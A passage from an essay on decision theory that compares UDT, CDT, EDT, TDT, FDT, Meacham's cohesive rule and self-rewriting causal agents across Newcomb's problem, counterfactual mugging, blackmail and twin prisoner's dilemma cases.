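which is positive when h is below 10/11. If the sample contained k heads in n flips, h is (k + 1)/(n + 2). After five heads in ten flips, h is 1/2 and the agent should pay. After nine heads in nine flips, h is exactly 10/11 and it makes no difference. After ten in ten, h is 11/12 and the agent should refuse.

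Now suppose that Omega instead considers every sample the agent might have seen. It adds up the agent's total probability of paying over all these samples, and gives the $100 with that probability. Omega asks for money only after heads, so let it weight each sample by the sample's probability given heads, which we can call w. By deciding to pay after some sample, the agent loses $10 in a share w of the heads cases, and adds w to its chance of $100 in every tails case. Before any flips, heads and tails are equally likely, because the biases average out. The decision is therefore worth

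0.5 × w × (−$10) + 0.5 × w × $100 = $45 × w.

This value is positive for every sample and doesn't depend on h, so the agent should pay no matter which sample it sees. The result depends somewhat on the weights. If Omega used each sample's overall probability instead, the value would be that probability times ($50 − $10 × h). This is still always positive, but if the agent had to pay $60 rather than $10, it should refuse whenever h exceeded 5/6.

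Suppose the agent has seen ten heads in ten flips and that, if Omega averages, it uses the probabilities given heads. The table shows how much better or worse paying after that sample is than refusing, according to the agent's beliefs at three dates.

| Belief date | Omega holds the sample fixed | Omega averages over samples |
|---|---|---|
| Before the sample | −$0.08 | $7.50 |
| After the sample, before the final flip | −$0.83 | −$7.78 |
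| After the final flip | −$10.00 | −$10.00 |

When Omega holds the sample fixed, the agent can safely update on it. A run of ten heads had a prior probability of 1/11, so updating on it multiplies the value of paying by eleven, which can't turn a loss into a gain. When Omega instead averages over samples, updating gives the wrong answer because it leaves out the cases where the agent saw some other sample, and paying after ten heads also raises what Omega gives the agent in those cases.

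The right belief date therefore depends on which information the predictor holds fixed when it works out what the agent would have done. The agent may update on that information. In this example it must not update on the final flip, because Omega supposes a different result for that flip. Beliefs from before the sample give the right answer under both procedures, provided they were reasonable.

Demski and colleagues generalize this by splitting the prior expectation by observation:

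E_p(u | φ) = Σ p(o | φ) × E_p(u | φ and o),

where φ specifies what the agent does after one particular observation. UDT acts as if it had updated on that observation when φ has a negligible effect both on the probabilities of the observations and on expected utility after all the others. The hitchhiker can't update safely because her willingness to pay affects the probability that she ever sees the town. In the mugging, willingness to pay has no effect on how the coin lands, but it changes what the agent receives after tails.

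### Binding oneself

An agent who could commit before Omega's toss would do so and gain $45 on average, even if she followed CDT or EDT. One might therefore blame an agent's failure to get this gain on her inability to commit rather than on her decision theory. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003) defend this view in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* with a case that involves no predictor.

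Satan has cut an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one at a time, faster and faster, so that the offers end within an hour. She may eat whatever she takes, but if she takes infinitely many pieces she must leave the Garden of Eden. In *Binding and Its Consequences*, Meacham (2010) values the pieces at 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and expulsion at −10. One more piece can never turn a finite number into an infinite number, so Eve gains by taking each piece, whatever she does about the others. If she reasons this way every time, she takes them all and ends up with 1 − 10 = −9. She would have had 0 if she had refused every piece, and about 0.999 if she had stopped after the first ten.

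If Eve can bind herself, she can commit to taking the first million pieces and no more. If she can't, and she is sure that her present choice won't influence her later ones, Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that rationality requires her to take every piece. They compare her to an infinite series of advisers in separate cubicles, each of whom decides about one piece. Adviser 37 can't affect what the others do, so he should recommend taking piece 37, and every other adviser should reason the same way. An evidential theorist could say that his refusal would be evidence that similar advisers were refusing too, but Arntzenius and colleagues are causal theorists and reject this. In their view, agents like Eve suffer "not for their irrationality, but for their inability to self bind".

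Meacham extracts a general principle from this defence: if a theory gives a bad result only for agents who can't bind themselves, the result doesn't count against the theory. He argues that we should reject this principle because an agent who can bind herself has additional options and so faces a different problem. A theory's success in that problem doesn't excuse its advice in the original one. Omniscient agents could also escape the consequences of a theory's bad advice, but we don't excuse the advice for that reason. Meacham accepts that the bad result wouldn't count against a particular theory if no rule could avoid it without binding, but he constructs a rule that can.

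### Meacham's cohesive decision theory

Meacham's rule, cohesive decision theory, advises an agent to do what she would have bound herself to do if she had been able to. A comprehensive strategy assigns an act to every decision problem that she might face, and its cohesive expected utility is

CoEU(CS) = Σ ic(w : CS) × iu(w).

Here CS is the strategy, the sum runs over possible worlds w, and ic and iu are the agent's initial probabilities and utilities. The colon is a placeholder: in an evidential version of the rule, ic(w : CS) is the probability of w given that she follows the strategy, and in a causal version it is a probability that reflects only what the strategy would bring about. The agent then performs the act that the best strategy assigns to her present problem. Eve's problem has no best strategy, because one more piece always improves on any finite number. Meacham therefore lets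 her use any strategy that comes close enough to the upper limit, so she may stop after some large number of pieces.

Unlike McClennen's resolute chooser, Meacham's agent doesn't need a prior plan or special willpower. She also uses what she has learned, because a strategy can assign different acts to problems in which she has different beliefs.

The rule "do what you would have bound yourself to do" can mislead when binding has side effects. Barnett's *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action* gives the example of a gym membership that costs $600 and is worth $550 to the customer. Last year the gym promised a $100 discount to anyone who filled in a form stating an intention to join, and the customer can't remember whether she did. Filling it in would have been sensible, since membership would then have been worth $50 more than it cost. But if p is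 her probability of having filled it in, joining now is worth $100 × p − $50, and she should not join if p is below one half. Being the sort of person who joins doesn't earn her the discount unless she filled in the form. Meacham's definition avoids this problem because it requires a binding act to lead to the same relevant outcomes as simply following the strategy would.

The evidential version of his cohesive rule is very close to UDT 1.1. Both evaluate a whole policy by the beliefs held before the evidence, so both recommend paying Omega. In Allan Gibbard and William Harper's variant of Newcomb's problem, both boxes are transparent. EDT and CDT recommend taking both boxes whatever the agent sees. The evidential cohesive rule and UDT 1.1 recommend taking only the box meant for the million, even though the agent can see the $1,000 in the other. Meacham counts this among his rule's counterintuitive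 consequences.

The agreement depends on giving both rules the same starting beliefs. If an agent's initial beliefs already included the result of Omega's toss, neither rule would advise her to pay after heads. Meacham thinks it would be arbitrary to use the first beliefs the agent happened to have. He prefers the beliefs she ought to have if she had no evidence.

UDT and Meacham's formula differ when the agent's values change. UDT has a single utility function, while Meacham's formula uses the agent's initial one, so someone who began by caring only about other people's happiness and now cares only about money would still have to act for the sake of their happiness. Meacham offers a second formula that uses her current utilities and replaces her initial probabilities with an average over what she now thinks they might have been. This formula is a borderline case between timeful and timeless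 rules. It mentions the agent's beginning, but it is timeless in the sense that it gives the same advice to any two agents who have the same beliefs, aims and options now, even if they began differently.

UDT 1.0 can also disagree with Meacham's rule when an agent expects to choose badly later. Meacham describes an alcoholic who enjoys the atmosphere of her local bar but expects that she would start drinking there. The best strategy is to go and not drink, so she goes under the cohesive rule. She also goes under UDT 1.1 if drinking counts as one of her choices. Under UDT 1.0, she evaluates going by her prior expectation of what she would do there, so she may stay home. The agent at the buttons lost $5 because of its low expectations about its other choice, whereas the alcoholic's low expectations protect her from drinking.

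The causal version of Meacham's cohesive rule differs from UDT over Newcomb's problem itself. Meacham considers a predictor who made the forecast before the agent was born. Even a causal agent who can bind herself then takes both boxes, because no commitment she could make would affect the forecast. The causal cohesive rule also recommends both boxes, because it evaluates a strategy only by what the strategy would cause. UDT recommends one box, because it conditions on the policy and so lets the forecast vary with it, however long ago the predictor made it. Barnett also reasons causally but recommends one box, because he treats the agent's policy as a cause of the forecast. He holds that by choosing to one-box, she chooses to have been the kind of agent who one-boxes. Meacham's causal agent can't choose what she was before she existed, so her intervention date is the beginning of her life,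 and her choice between the boxes depends on whether the predictor made the forecast before or after that date.

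## Rules that refer to when the agent was written

The intervention date of Meacham's causal agent is the beginning of her life. An agent who rewrites her own decision rule has a later intervention date, which is when she rewrites the rule, and she keeps that date from then on.

### What a CDT agent writes

Suppose a CDT agent discovers at 7:00 that she can replace her decision rule with any other. She treats the available rules as her options and asks what would happen if she installed each one. One standard way for her to answer is to draw a diagram with an arrow from every cause to its effects. She erases the arrows that lead into her present choice, sets the choice to the option she is considering, and traces the consequences along the remaining arrows. Everything not downstream of the choice stays as it was. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, call the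 altered diagram a causal counterfactual.

The agent's choice of box affects little except her winnings, while her choice of rule affects everything she does later and the forecasts of anyone who examines her from then on. CDT can therefore recommend a rule at 7:00 even though it would recommend against following that rule's advice once she is at the boxes.

If she foresaw exactly one difficult problem, a patch would be enough. *Timeless Decision Theory* gives the example of a rule that maximizes causal expected utility except in Newcomb's problem, where it takes one box. But she may not know which predictors she will meet, so she needs a rule that finds the right answer as each problem comes up. Soares and Fallenstein describe that rule. From time t onwards, the agent does whatever would have been best according to a causal counterfactual constructed at t. In notation like that for UDT 1.1,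 she follows the policy

π\* = argmax E_t(u | do_t(π)),

where E_t is the expected value by her beliefs at t, and do_t(π) means installing π at t while leaving alone everything that the installation doesn't cause. The t is both the belief date and the intervention date, and unlike the dates in ordinary CDT it stays the same as time passes.

Soares and Fallenstein say that an agent's preferences determine which action is best only in combination with the way she constructs counterfactuals, and they call this combination her optimization target. An ordinary CDT agent's target changes over time, even though she wants the same outcomes, because she treats more and more things as beyond her influence. If she rewrites herself at 7:00, the target stops changing. The resulting agent, Son of CDT, can reach the boxes at 10:00 and still treat a forecast made at 9:00 as something she can influence.

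### Examined at five or examined at nine

Suppose the rewritten agent faces Newcomb's problem at 10:00, with the usual prizes and a predictor that is right 99% of the time. In one version, the predictor examined her at 9:00. In the other, it examined her at 5:00 and could foresee both the rewriting and what she would do afterwards. She knows which version she is in.

If the predictor examined her at 9:00, the rule she installed at 7:00 affected its forecast. Seen from 7:00, taking one box averages $990,000 and taking both averages $11,000, so she takes one. If the predictor examined her at 5:00, the forecast was already fixed when she installed the rule. Seen from 7:00, the second box adds $1,000 whether or not the million is there, so she takes both. The predictor will usually have expected this, so she averages $11,000.

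| Rule she follows at 10:00 | Examined at 5:00 | Examined at 9:00 |
|---|---|---|
| CDT, with no rewriting | Both boxes, $11,000 | Both boxes, $11,000 |
| The rule that CDT wrote at 7:00 | Both boxes, $11,000 | One box, $990,000 |
| UDT | One box, $990,000 | One box, $990,000 |

The two columns differ only in the hour of the examination. The prizes and the predictor's accuracy are the same, and the opaque box is closed in both. If she had rewritten herself at 4:00 instead, she would take one box in both cases. The rule is therefore timeful, since two agents with the same beliefs and aims could face the same boxes at 10:00 and choose differently only because one rewrote herself three hours earlier than the other.

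The version of the agent that the predictor studied matters, not when the predictor studied it. If the predictor starts work at 9:00 with an exact record of the agent as she was at 5:00, it counts as a 5:00 predictor, because nothing she did at 7:00 changed the record.

The agent can defend taking both boxes from the five-o'clock predictor. At 7:00, she could no longer affect its forecast, so a rule that left the second box behind would have given up $1,000 and gained nothing. She can admit that one-boxers do better and that she would have been richer with a different rule from the start. *Timeless Decision Theory* tests how far a causal agent would take this by supposing that the opaque box may contain a device that could save the Earth from a black hole. An onlooker pleads with the causal agent to become a one-boxer, even though the predictor has already left. He agrees that it would have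 been better to switch earlier, regrets not having thought about the problem in time, and takes both boxes. The onlooker could have persuaded him only by reaching him before the predictor did.

This defence is consistent, but it is not quite the usual argument for taking both boxes, which relies on the contents being fixed at the time of the choice. With the nine-o'clock predictor they are fixed too, yet the rewritten agent declines the extra $1,000. To justify treating the two boxes differently, she has to say that the contents of one were already settled at 7:00, whereas an ordinary CDT agent never has to mention such a time.

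She also behaves differently if she is unsure of the hour. Suppose she will never learn when the predictor examined her, and at 7:00 she gives probability p to its doing so after the rewriting. Compared with taking both boxes, taking one gains $979,000 on average if the examination comes afterwards and loses $1,000 if it came before. The average gain is

p × $979,000 − (1 − p) × $1,000 = $980,000 × p − $1,000,

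which is positive when p is above 1/980, or about 0.1%. An agent who thinks there is a 1% chance of a later examination will therefore take one box. If the predictor in fact examined her at 5:00 and foresaw her uncertainty, it will usually have filled the box, and she averages $990,000. An agent who knew the hour for certain would average $11,000 from the same predictor.

### Blackmail from the original code

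Soares and Fallenstein use a blackmail case to show why forecasts that predate the rewriting could matter. A trading program has made a lot of money. A researcher has its source code and can predict perfectly what it will do. He has written a computer virus that would crash the market, costing him and the program at least $150 million each. Once released, the virus can be stopped only if the program pays $100 million. The researcher is cautious, so he releases it only if he is confident that the program will pay.

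A program that follows CDT will pay once the virus is out, since losing $100 million is better than losing $150 million. The researcher foresees this and releases the virus. If the program had been able to rewrite itself before he obtained its code, it would have made itself refuse to pay, and he would not have released the virus.

Now suppose the researcher has a copy of the program's original code. The program knows this and can still rewrite itself before he decides whether to release the virus. Refusing still looks like the better policy. If the original code would lead the program to install a refusal, the researcher would see this and not release the virus.

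But a CDT program won't install the refusal. It reasons that the researcher's forecast depends on what a program with the original code would do, and that nothing it does now can affect this. If he expects a refusal, he won't release the virus, whether or not the program installs the refusal. If he expects payment, he will release it, and a program that can't pay will lose $150 million instead of $100 million. If p is the program's probability that he expects payment, installing the refusal increases its expected loss by $50 million × p. Soares and Fallenstein note that a program certain of being blackmailed would spend $49 million to avoid having the refusal installed.

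They argue that the program would choose not to rewrite itself to refuse, even if it could do so before the researcher got hold of the original code, because that code would already be fixed. A program that starts out with CDT therefore can't rewrite itself early enough to deal with this threat. The programmer acts before the program exists, and her choice of the original code affects what the researcher will find in it, so by causal reasoning she should write a program that refuses.

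### Before and after copying

The same problem arises with copies, even when no one makes a forecast. Suppose an agent will play a single round of the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of herself. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Soares and Fallenstein let the agent rewrite herself at time 1, copy her at time 2, let each copy rewrite itself at time 3, and have the copies play at time 4.

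Any rule she installs at time 1 will end up in both players. If she remains a CDT agent, both will defect and get 1 each. If she installs a rule of cooperating with her copy, both will get 2, so under CDT she should install it.

Suppose she doesn't. At time 3, each copy knows that the other will decide as it does, but its causal calculation holds the other's decision about rewriting fixed. Let p be the probability that the other will cooperate. A copy that rewrites itself to cooperate expects 2 × p, while a copy that leaves itself alone and defects expects 3 × p + 1 × (1 − p) = 2 × p + 1. Defecting is better by 1 whatever p is, so neither copy rewrites itself, and each gets 1.

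This calculation would be right for a programmer who could edit only one copy, since making that copy defect would not change the other. At time 3, each copy reasons as if it were that programmer, although the other copy is bound to make the same edit.

The stakes can be as high as in Newcomb's problem. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, describe a version in which two psychological twins each get $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect, while a lone defector gets $1,001,000. They credit David Lewis with showing that this has the same structure as Newcomb's problem. The twin's choice corresponds to the forecast. With these payoffs, a causal agent who first considers rewriting herself after the copying ends up with $999,000 less than one who considers it beforehand.

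Agents who follow identical rules can also defect against each other because of when they were copied. Suppose somebody copies a CDT agent at 5:00, the original and the copy each rewrite themselves at 7:00, and somebody copies both of them again at 8:00. There are now four agents with the same rule and the same aims, and each knows that the other three reason exactly as she does. Each cooperates with the one who split from her at 8:00, because the same rewriting produced them both. She defects against the other two, because their line split from hers before 7:00, and when she rewrote herself she treated their rewriting as independent of hers.

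### What evidential agents would write

Son of CDT differs from an evidential agent, even though she takes one box from predictors who examine her later. Yudkowsky and Soares show this with two offers. A CDT agent would eagerly accept an offer to bind her to one-boxing before the predictor makes its forecast. The second offer concerns the smoking lesion problem, in which a lesion makes people enjoy smoking and tends to give them cancer, but smoking itself does no harm. She would refuse an offer to bind her never to smoke, even one that took effect before any cancer had spread, because giving up smoking wouldn't remove the lesion. Her successor therefore takes one box and smokes, whereas an agent following standard EDT would take one box and not smoke.

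An EDT agent also has reasons to rewrite herself, but different dates matter to her. *Timeless Decision Theory* describes a trial in which participants are randomly assigned one of two sodas to drink. One soda gives people an unconscious desire for chocolate ice cream, and those who drink it are later given $1,000,000. The other gives them an unconscious desire for vanilla and brings no reward. Participants then choose an ice cream, and those who eat vanilla receive an extra $1,000. Among past participants, 90% of those who chose each flavour had drunk the matching soda.

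When an EDT agent chooses her ice cream, taking chocolate is strong evidence that she drank the soda linked to the $1,000,000. Chocolate is therefore worth 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $900,000 to her, and vanilla is worth 0.1 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $101,000. But before she drinks anything, committing to a flavour gives her no evidence about which soda she will get. Vanilla is then worth $501,000 and chocolate $500,000, so she would adopt a rule of eating vanilla.

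In Newcomb's problem, by contrast, an EDT agent who rewrites herself at 7:00 would install one-boxing even for a predictor that made its forecast at 5:00, provided she hasn't learned the forecast. Installing the rule is good evidence that the predictor expected her to install it. So the time of the forecast makes no difference to her, but it matters whether she rewrites herself before or after drinking the soda.

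### Is the date arbitrary?

The intervention date is 7:00 only because the agent happened to get her opportunity then. If it had come at 4:00, she would have had a different rule for the rest of her life. Yet one-boxing pays the same no matter when she decides on it. *Timeless Decision Theory* calls a problem time-invariant if anyone who takes a given action at a given time gets the same outcome no matter when they decided on it. Newcomb's problem is time-invariant because a good predictor rewards people who decide to one-box at the last minute just as much as people who decided a week before. On this view, a rule that treats the five-o'clock and nine-o'clock predictors differently depends on a difference that doesn't affect its results.

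A causal theorist can reject this standard. Someone who commits herself before the forecast causes the predictor to put the million in the box, while someone who decides afterwards finds it already there, and for a causal theorist that difference should matter. *Timeless Decision Theory* replies that an agent who compares rules in advance, and cares only about their outcomes, will see no difference between two rules that always produce the same action and the same payoff. That is correct for problems that lie ahead of her, but it doesn't help with a forecast made before she begins comparing rules. For that forecast, a causal agent calculates at 7:00 that one-boxing would leave her $1,000 worse off.

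She could avoid mentioning a date by making a more general resolution. The same work introduces Reena, a resolute causal agent who worries about facing a problem like Newcomb's without warning. She resolves that in any such problem, she will take the action that has the best outcome for people whom the predictor expects to take it. This resolution has no cut-off date. Reena has good causal reasons to make it for predictors who haven't yet examined her, which is the case the work discusses. But CDT gives her no reason to extend it to predictions that already exist. By her own standards, she would do better to add a clause exempting them, which would reintroduce the date.

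Whether the date is arbitrary depends on what we want the rule for. If we want to predict what a CDT agent would become, the date is no more arbitrary than any other fact about her history. But if we want to know how a rational agent should choose, it is hard to see why the answer should depend on when she first had access to her own decision rule. CDT explains why the agent at 7:00 prefers that date, but not why anyone else should prefer it.

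### Whether to trust the successor

Son of CDT is also hard to reason about. Suppose she breaks down in the desert at noon and a driver stops. To work out whether she will pay him later, we have to know whether he formed his opinion of her before or after 7:00, what she believed at 7:00, and what a CDT agent with those beliefs would have wanted her to do. We understand CDT fairly well, but we can describe its successor only as the rule a CDT agent would choose.

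The usual case for CDT doesn't support the successor either. CDT's main attraction is the principle that an agent shouldn't act as though she controlled something she can't affect. Son of CDT violates that principle when she leaves $1,000 behind because of a forecast made an hour ago. If we had an independent reason to approve of what she does, we could adopt her rule for that reason, without first imagining a CDT agent who rewrites herself.

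One reply is that if we trust the original agent's decisions, we should also trust her decision about what to become, and if we don't, we already have a problem whether or not she can rewrite herself. On this view, replacing her decision rule is one of many consequential things she might do, and we have no more need to analyse her successor separately than to check each of her other choices.

This is a reasonable answer to the question of whether the possibility of rewriting makes a CDT agent less reliable. It is less helpful for choosing between decision theories, because CDT's judgements at different times conflict. At 7:00 CDT recommends taking one box from the nine-o'clock predictor, and at 10:00 it recommends against the same act. We can't trust both judgements, and preferring the earlier one already gives the agent's past standpoint authority over her present choice. If earlier judgements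 are better, it is also unclear why we should stop at 7:00. Somebody using CDT to choose the trading program's original code would have protected it from the researcher, but the program, using CDT later, declines that protection.

### Possibilities that the rewriting leaves out

By 7:00, the agent may have ruled out possibilities that an updateless agent would still consider. A successor who works from her 7:00 beliefs and causal influence never considers those possibilities.

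Counterfactual mugging shows this because it involves both a forecast and a piece of news. As before, an agent who would pay Omega $10 after heads gets $100 after tails, and here the coin lands heads. The table gives the value of a policy of paying, as calculated at 7:00. That value depends on when she learns how the coin landed and when Omega examines her.

| She learns that it landed heads | Omega examines her at 5:00 | Omega examines her at 9:00 |
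|---|---|---|
| At 6:00 | −$10 | −$10 |
| At 10:00 | −$5 | $45 |

She pays only if both the news and the examination come after the rewriting. If she learns the result at 10:00 but Omega examined her at 5:00, then at 7:00 she still gives tails a probability of one half and regards the reward as beyond her influence. If she learned the result at 6:00, tails no longer counts in her calculation, so she has no reason to install a rule for the sake of what would have happened on tails.

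Rewriting can therefore preserve the agent's concern for possibilities that are still open to her, but it can't restore her concern for those she has already dismissed. To keep caring about those, she would have needed values that covered them from the beginning. One could try to define such values, fixed across all the situations an agent might be in, and let only her decision methods vary. It isn't clear how to do this for situations with different physical laws, or for agents who don't know which laws apply to them.

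A causal agent needn't see anything to repair here, because she knows at 7:00 that the coin didn't land tails, and she would rather have the $10. The omission counts against her successor only if paying Omega was the right choice.

### Agents whom nobody examined beforehand

The exact date may matter little in practice for many agents. Suppose a woman resolves today always to act as she would have wanted to commit herself to acting. She could apply the resolution to every forecast of her behaviour or only to those made after today. The two versions give different advice only if somebody made a forecast before today that depends on which version she would choose. It seems unlikely that anybody has studied her closely enough to predict that choice. If she thinks there is a one in a thousand chance of meeting such a person, even by causal reasoning the broader resolution costs her an average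 of only $1 in a problem with Newcomb's prizes.

How closely the forecaster must have studied her depends on the stakes. When one box holds $1,000 and the other may hold $1,000,000, people who make the broader resolution will be richer on average than people who make the narrower one if he is just over 0.1 percentage points more likely to fill the box for them, so a slight ability to read character could be enough. If the opaque box could contain only $2,000, the difference would have to be more than 50 percentage points. For everyday favours between people who barely know each other, the date can probably be ignored, though this is less clear when a small sacrifice would secure a very large benefit.

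A computer program is in a weaker position than the woman, because someone may have kept an exact copy of its original code. Soares and Fallenstein point out that anyone with access to that code can put the program into a problem that began before its rewriting. The date can matter even if nobody has made a forecast. Suppose a manufacturer sells two machines with identical CDT software, and each rewrites itself on its first day in a different town. If they later meet in a prisoner's dilemma, each will treat the other's rewriting as independent of its own, and both will defect.

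## How the question of dates differs from other disputes between decision theories

The two machines would have cooperated if both had followed UDT. They would also have cooperated if both had followed EDT, which uses only present beliefs, because each would have treated its own choice as evidence about the other's. So cooperation here doesn't require UDT's earlier belief date. UDT differs in several ways from the rule that the CDT machines wrote for themselves, and we have to separate these differences to find out which one matters in a given problem.

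### Where each difference enters the calculation

Most of the rules so far are variations on one formula. The agent chooses

x\* = argmax E_b(u | do_t(x)),

where x is an option, E_b is the expected value by her beliefs at date b, and do_t(x) means supposing x while leaving alone everything that an intervention at date t wouldn't affect.

An updateful rule sets the belief date, b, to the present, which is equivalent to conditioning the prior on everything the agent has observed. An updateless rule uses the prior without this conditioning.

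The intervention date t determines where in the causal diagram the agent cuts the incoming arrows, and therefore whether a forecast made at 9:00 can vary with her choice.

The range of x, written under "argmax" in full notation, is the set of options the agent compares. These may be the acts open to her now or whole policies.

The operation "do" represents the kind of dependence the agent cares about. EDT replaces do_t(x) with x. Under a logical rule, the agent supposes that her decision procedure returns x and lets everything that depends on this result vary.

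A decision theory's formula has no term for the authority of earlier plans. An agent gets an answer each time she uses the formula, but it doesn't determine whether she should use it again in the evening or carry out the answer she got in the morning.

### Timeless and functional decision theory

Yudkowsky and Soares explain logical dependence with two calculators on opposite sides of the world. If one shows 7,336 as the sum of 6,288 and 1,048, we expect the other to show it too, although neither influences the other. If both calculators happen to be pink, that is a coincidence, and buying a green one here wouldn't have changed the colour of the other. They think a good predictor's prediction is related to the agent's decision as one calculator's answer is to the other's. A lesion that makes people enjoy smoking isn't related to the decision in this way, because it doesn't compute what anyone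 will decide.

Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory (TDT) adds nodes for abstract computations to an ordinary causal diagram, including one for the computation the agent is carrying out. *Timeless Decision Theory* says that the agent should decide as if she were determining that computation's output. In Newcomb's problem, the forecast and the act both depend on this node. If she supposes that the output is "one box", both change, so she compares an expected $990,000 with an expected $11,000 and takes one box. She doesn't have to believe that her act causes the box to have been filled earlier.

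CDT cuts the act off from this node. In *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory* (2009), Yudkowsky objects that a causal agent therefore considers the million equally likely whether she takes one box or two, although the source code that produces her act is connected to the code that Omega examined. He thinks CDT makes the same kind of error about smoking. It recommends the right act, but it estimates her risk of cancer from the general rate for someone who has chosen to smoke, which differs from her actual risk.

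Functional decision theory (FDT) is the successor that Yudkowsky and Soares proposed. Its published formula is

a\* = argmax E_p(u | do(F(o) = a)),

where F(o) is the output of the agent's decision function on observation o, and p is her probability distribution. They point out two differences from CDT. FDT intervenes on the output of a function instead of on a physical act. It also handles news differently: when the observation changes from o to o′, a CDT agent conditions on o′, while an FDT agent keeps p and intervenes on F(o′) instead of F(o).

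The formula has a serious gap. If F(o) is in fact "one box", then supposing that it is "two boxes" is like supposing that 6,288 and 1,048 add up to something other than 7,336. We need to know what else would be different in that case, and Yudkowsky and Soares have no general method for finding out, which they call perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. Schwarz asks in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018) why the supposition has to be impossible. The agent could instead suppose that she is the kind of agent who takes two boxes in this problem, which might have been true. Yudkowsky and Soares seem to rule this out by having her hold fixed that she follows FDT.

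### Eight theories on five dimensions

Question marks show the entries that are open to dispute.

| Theory | Belief date | Intervention date | Compares | Dependence | Does an earlier plan bind? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | Present | Present | Acts | Causal | No |
| EDT | Present | None | Acts | Evidential | No |
| TDT | Present (?) | None | Acts | Logical | No |
| UDT 1.0 | Before observing | None | Acts | Evidential or logical (?) | No |
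| UDT 1.1 | Before observing | None | Policies | Evidential or logical (?) | No |
| FDT | Before observing (?) | None | Acts or policies (?) | Logical | No |
| Resolute choice | When she planned (?) | When she planned, if causal | Policies | Any | Yes |
| Son of CDT | When she rewrote herself | When she rewrote herself | Policies | Causal | No (?) |

TDT is timeless in this report's sense as well as in name, since it refers only to the agent's present beliefs. The entry for its belief date is doubtful because of Parfit's hitchhiker. In a 2009 post on *Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky says that his theory handles that problem, which means that the motorist pays in town. Yet if she holds her arrival fixed while considering whether to refuse, refusing saves her $1,000. His claim makes sense if she doesn't have to hold it fixed, because if her decision procedure had returned "refuse", the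 driver would have foreseen it and she wouldn't be in town. On that reading, TDT updates only on things her decision couldn't have affected.

In UDT, it is hard to say what supposing an output means. Demski and colleagues write the rule with ordinary conditional probabilities, as EDT would. Dai also wanted UDT to stay close to EDT, and *Timeless Decision Theory* gives this as his reason for declining to co-author the paper on FDT, which drew heavily on causal intuitions. But he would have the agent condition on a statement about a program, such as "this source code returns Y on input X". If the code returns Z, the statement is a contradiction, and the agent can condition on it only if she is uncertain about logical facts. UDT could therefore be classed as evidential, because it uses conditional probabilities, or as logical, because the statements it conditions on are about what a program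 returns.

Opinions also differ about whether FDT is updateless. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, classify it as updateless, while *Timeless Decision Theory* describes it as a general framework that is neutral on the question. The formula supports MacDermott and colleagues in one respect, because it never conditions on o. But it leaves open which beliefs p contains, and Yudkowsky and Soares allow that an agent's model of the world may be a distribution already updated on what she has seen. Suppose she learned at 6:00 that Omega's coin landed heads, includes this in p, and treats only Omega's request at 10:00 as o. Under FDT, she should then keep her $10. If p still gives the coin even chances and o includes the result, she should pay. Her choice therefore depends on when the beliefs in p were formed, and the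 published theory doesn't specify which p to use.

The other doubtful entry for FDT, whether it compares acts or policies, is easier to settle. The published formula compares acts, but Yudkowsky and Soares say in a footnote that they prefer a version that compares policies. They add that the choice makes no difference to the problems they discuss.

For McClennen's resolute chooser, the table gives the date of her plan. She updates her beliefs after that date, but the later beliefs don't affect what she does where the plan applies. Son of CDT is harder to place on the last dimension. An agent who wrote down a full list of instructions at 7:00 is following a plan, while one who recalculates from her 7:00 beliefs at each choice is not. Both behave the same way, so the entry makes no practical difference.

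Some people would object to using a single table. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* includes the complaint that FDT answers a different question from CDT and EDT, which makes it odd to compare them side by side. If CDT identifies the best act and FDT identifies the best procedure to have, the two could give different answers about the boxes without contradicting each other. The table can't settle whether the complaint is right, because it only shows what each rule calculates.

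### Changing one thing at a time

If p excludes the observation, TDT and the version of FDT that compares acts differ only in the date of the beliefs they use. This difference matters in counterfactual mugging, where the agent pays under FDT, as she does under UDT, but refuses under TDT because she conditions on heads before she considers her options. Her decision couldn't have changed how the coin landed, so the reading of TDT on which she pays in Parfit's hitchhiker doesn't help here. In Newcomb's problem, she observes nothing about the forecast before she chooses, so updating does no harm and she can take one box under TDT.

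Yudkowsky accepted this result about his own theory but was unhappy with it. In his version of the mugging, Omega asks for $1,000 after heads and gives $1,000,000 after tails to people who would have paid after heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of $499,500. He wrote that an agent who expected such problems would rewrite herself to pay, then added, "I don't have a general theory which replies 'Yes'." Dai published his updateless theory the following month.

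We need a theory that isn't in the table to isolate the intervention date. MacDermott and colleagues draw causal diagrams in which every variable has a second node for the mechanism that sets it. The mechanism for the agent's act is her decision rule, and in Newcomb's problem an arrow runs from this rule to the forecast. CDT intervenes on the act. What they call updateless CDT intervenes on the decision rule and doesn't condition on observations.

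In the ordinary Newcomb's problem, the agent makes no relevant observation and faces only one situation, so neither conditioning nor choosing a whole policy makes a difference. Even so, CDT takes both boxes and updateless CDT takes one, because only updateless CDT intervenes before the forecast. The name "updateless" is a little misleading here, since the difference in advice has nothing to do with updating.

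UDT 1.0 and UDT 1.1 differ only in whether they compare acts or policies, and they handle the problem with the red and green buttons differently. Yudkowsky described a related limitation of his own theory, TDT. It works when other people's behaviour depends only on the agent's choice in the case at hand, as the driver's does. It doesn't generally work with somebody who says, "I'll cooperate only if you would cooperate when I do and defect when I don't." That person responds to the agent's pattern of choices. Yudkowsky didn't know where the reasoning should stop when the agent's pattern also depends on the other person's, except in symmetrical cases.

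EDT and TDT differ over the kind of dependence that matters. Both use present beliefs, compare acts and have no intervention date. They agree about Newcomb's problem but disagree about the smoking lesion. Yudkowsky and Soares value smoking at $1,000 and avoiding death from cancer at $1,000,000, and they give people with the lesion a 99% chance of cancer and everyone else a 1% chance. Suppose also that 90% of smokers and 10% of non-smokers have the lesion, and that the agent knows nothing else about her own case. Then 10.8% of smokers escape cancer, compared with 89.2% of non-smokers. Under EDT, smoking is worth $109,000 and not smoking is worth $892,000, so she should refrain. Under TDT, her chance of having the lesion is the same whatever she decides, so smoking is $1,000 better.

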